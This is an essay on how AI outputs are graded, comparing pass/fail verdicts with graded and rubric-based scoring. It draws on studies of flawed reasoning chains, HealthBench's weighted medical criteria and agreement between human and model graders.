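A response can contain an error and still give a valid argument for its answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 written chains of reasoning that reached the right answer but contained an error. In eight, the error was in an exploratory attempt or the model had repaired it before the end. Seven had a mistake in a side claim, and another seven had a slip in arithmetic or algebra that did not affect the conclusion. Only two lacked a valid argument for the answer. In one of these, about a mute on a violin's bridge, the model's argument was wrong, but the mute's added mass happened to change the quantity in question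 in the direction the model had given. A grader who failed every response containing an error would have failed the 22 harmless cases along with these two.

A larger gap turned up in an audit from November 2026. Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, studied a system in which language models rewrite an answer as a chain of justified steps, and other models then certify the chain or decline to. It certified 105 answers to GPQA science questions. An outside model then audited all the certified chains without seeing the answer key. The published counts imply this breakdown:

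| | Auditor accepts the chain | Auditor rejects the chain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer matches the key | 67 | 25 | 92 |
| Answer does not match | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| Total | 71 | 34 | 105 |

The answers were right 87.6% of the time, but the auditor accepted only 67.6% of the reasoning chains, or 61.0% under a stricter rule for combining its verdicts with a second auditor's.

Some of the 25 right answers with rejected chains may have had sound reasoning. No person or proof checker verified the auditor's verdicts. The auditor was given a shortened version of each chain, and 20 of its 34 rejections were for unsupported steps rather than incorrect ones. It also accepted four chains that led to answers the key marks wrong, so it probably missed some errors. Two proprietary auditors agreed moderately well on the 57 chains they both finished (kappa 0.57). Open-weight auditors accepted roughly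 nine in ten chains and agreed with one another no more often than chance. The audit is good evidence that an answer can match the key without a sound argument behind it, but it doesn't reliably show how often that happens.

Binary grading gives no credit for good reasoning that ends in a wrong answer. Thailand's bar exam gives such an essay 2 to 4 points and reserves higher marks for essays with the right conclusion. The grader must therefore decide whether the conclusion is right, which isn't always obvious. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes an essay about a partnership's debts that two human graders gave 3 and 4 points because they judged the conclusion wrong but the reasoning good. A third person gave it 0. Three language models graded the conclusion as matching the official answer and gave the essay 4, 4 and 5.5 points.

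### Severity and quality

Under binary scoring, a misspelt drug name and a fatal dose can both score 0. HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations, tries to separate such cases with rubrics written by physicians. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and a response earns or loses those points if it meets the criterion. The score is

score = points earned / total of all positive points

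In *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) work through an example from their company's medical assistant. A clinician writes that a patient with haemophilia, whose blood doesn't clot properly, is still bleeding into a joint after treatment and has falling blood pressure. A table in the paper includes a hypothetical version of the assistant's response that also says to call for help at once.

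| Criterion | Points if met | Actual response | With a call for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | 0 | +10 |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Mentions giving fluids | +7 | +7 | +7 |
| Gives a specific dose of the clotting treatment | +8 | 0 | 0 |
| Total, out of 25 | | −3 | 17 |

One sentence raises the response's score from −3 points to 17, or 68%. A binary grader could fail both versions for omitting the dose, although the first might lead to the patient's death.

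The scoring that Ravichandran and colleagues describe also loses some of this detail, because it turns any negative result into 0. The actual response would therefore tie with one that also left out the fluids and earned −10. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, keeps negative scores for individual cases when it compares graders, so the response without the fluids would score lower.

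A pass can also hide defects unrelated to correctness. An agent might book the right flight but cancel the customer's hotel by mistake, and a checker that looks only at the flight would pass it. METR's maintainers rejected some working code because it was poorly written, and Lean's kernel will pass a proof that nobody can read. A finer scale does not help if it still measures only correctness. ProofBench's marks, for example, cover mathematical correctness but not clarity or elegance. HealthBench has separate criteria for communication, so a reader can see whether a model lost points for being wrong or for being hard to follow.

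### The case for pass or fail

Many practitioners still prefer binary verdicts. AI Evals FAQ's *Why do you recommend binary (pass/fail) evaluations instead of 1-5 ratings* (2025) argues that graders interpret the difference between a 3 and a 4 differently and choose middle values to avoid hard decisions. A binary verdict makes them decide and is quicker.

The FAQ also claims that rating scales need larger samples to detect a difference, which is doubtful as a general rule. If marks run from 0 to 1 and average μ, their variance is at most μ(1 − μ), the variance of a pass-or-fail verdict with the same average. With marks spread evenly from 0 to 7, an evaluator needs fewer than half as many outputs as with pass-or-fail verdicts to measure the average equally precisely. The FAQ's rule holds only if graders bunch their marks so closely that the difference between two models' average marks shrinks.

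The evidence on agreement is stronger. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for AI research assistants, people and model graders judged whether reports met a list of criteria. The benchmark measures agreement between people and models with macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each label and averages the results. A score of 1 means perfect agreement. Scores were 0.72 to 0.76 with two labels, and 0.53 to 0.57 when graders could also choose a middle label. Part of that drop comes from the measure, since random guessing scores about 0.5 with two equally common labels and about 0.33 with three.

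In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) tested an older model, Qwen 2.5 72B, on grading answers to school science questions. When the number of labels rose from two to five, the model's accuracy fell from 76% to 57%, and its kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, fell from 0.51 to 0.34. Its most common mistake was confusing correct answers with partly correct ones. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) found much the same with 17 small models in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*. When answers were hard to grade, the models labelled all sorts of them "partially correct", and often passed the ones that really were partially correct.

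People have trouble with detailed labels too. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), annotators mostly agreed on whether an answer to a riddle was right, with kappas from 0.59 to 1.00 across language communities. When they had to choose among 13 types of error, kappa was 0.41 at best, partly because the instructions left room for interpretation.

Olympiad marking shows that people can use a detailed scale well if they have a good marking scheme. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in 48 solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Two experts gave the same mark to 58% of the solutions and were within a point of each other on 85%. Their weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.76. The best of the 14 models had a kappa below 0.70 with a reference solution and marking scheme, and at most 0.53 without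 them. Some models were also very lenient, and in one set-up with both the reference solution and marking scheme, Gemini 3 Pro gave an average of 1.35 points too many.

The number of levels in a grading scale also matters. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared three numerical scales and found that 0 to 5 gave the closest agreement between people and models on most benchmarks.

ProofAutoGrader, a model grader from *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), is least accurate on partly correct proofs. It grades proofs as correct (7 points), almost correct (6), partial progress (1) or incorrect (0). According to *Hyperagents* (2026), a study of AI agents that improve their own code, it labelled 91.67% of the correct proofs accurately. But it labelled 98 of the almost correct proofs as correct and only 13 as almost correct. It also labelled 137 of the partial-progress proofs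 as incorrect and only 47 as partial progress.

If both "correct" and "almost correct" proofs passed and the rest failed, a binary verdict would hide all 235 of those mistakes, because the grade given and the right grade would always fall on the same side of the line. If only flawless proofs passed, the 98 almost correct ones would be false accepts. How reliable a binary grader seems therefore depends on where the evaluator draws the line and how many outputs fall close to it.

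### A rubric is many small verdicts

As a compromise, the FAQ suggests replacing a rating with several binary checks, such as whether an answer includes each of five expected facts. HealthBench works this way on a large scale. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench's rubrics to grade 3,474 of Google's AI-written answers to medical searches, which required 41,180 separate verdicts from GPT-4.1. The typical answer had 12 criteria. Across all the answers, 28,962 criteria described content that should appear and 12,218 described content to avoid.

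Splitting a grade into criteria makes each decision simpler, but somebody still has to decide how much each criterion counts. In the haemophilia case, the rubric penalises the missing call for help twice, by withholding 10 points and deducting another 10. Without the deduction, the same verdicts would give 7 points out of 25, or 28%, instead of a negative score. The weights therefore determine whether good treatment advice can make up for failing to call for help. *Does the Citation Matter?* repeats an analysis without the criteria about seeking care to check how much they affect its results.

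Physicians also disagree about verdicts on individual criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts, covering 34 widely used criteria. At least two physicians had judged each case, and they split on 22.5% of cases. Differences in physicians' strictness explain only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria explain 15.8%. Almost all the rest depends on the particular case, so replacing a few harsh graders would barely reduce disagreement.

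Better-written cases might reduce disagreement a little. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement but explained only about 3% of the variation in it. Real medical uncertainty made no measurable difference to the odds.

Graders still disagree when many verdicts are added into one score. On *JHealthBench-L*, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of criteria (kappa 0.51), and their total scores for the same case differed by 0.235 on average, where 1 is full marks. The score for any single response is therefore rough, though a benchmark average over thousands of cases will be much steadier.

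Averaging over cases also doesn't remove consistent differences between graders. *MeditronFO* (2026) compared its own HealthBench scores for the model gpt-oss-120b with those OpenAI had published using GPT-4.1 as the grader. With Gemma-4-31B as the grader, the score was 6.9 points higher than OpenAI's on the full benchmark and 6.4 points lower on the subset of criteria that physicians had agreed on. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, it was 16.3 points higher on the full benchmark and 27.4 points higher on the hardest questions. The runs may have differed in other ways, so the choice of grader may not explain all of these differences.

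Gemma-4-31B agreed with physicians' verdicts slightly more than physicians agreed with one another, with a macro F1 of 0.698 compared with 0.672. As with the graders of trivia answers, the total score can still shift even when single verdicts agree closely, and with a rubric, mistakes on heavily weighted criteria shift it most. *MeditronFO* therefore compares models only when the same grader has scored them all, and doesn't compare its results with published HealthBench scores.
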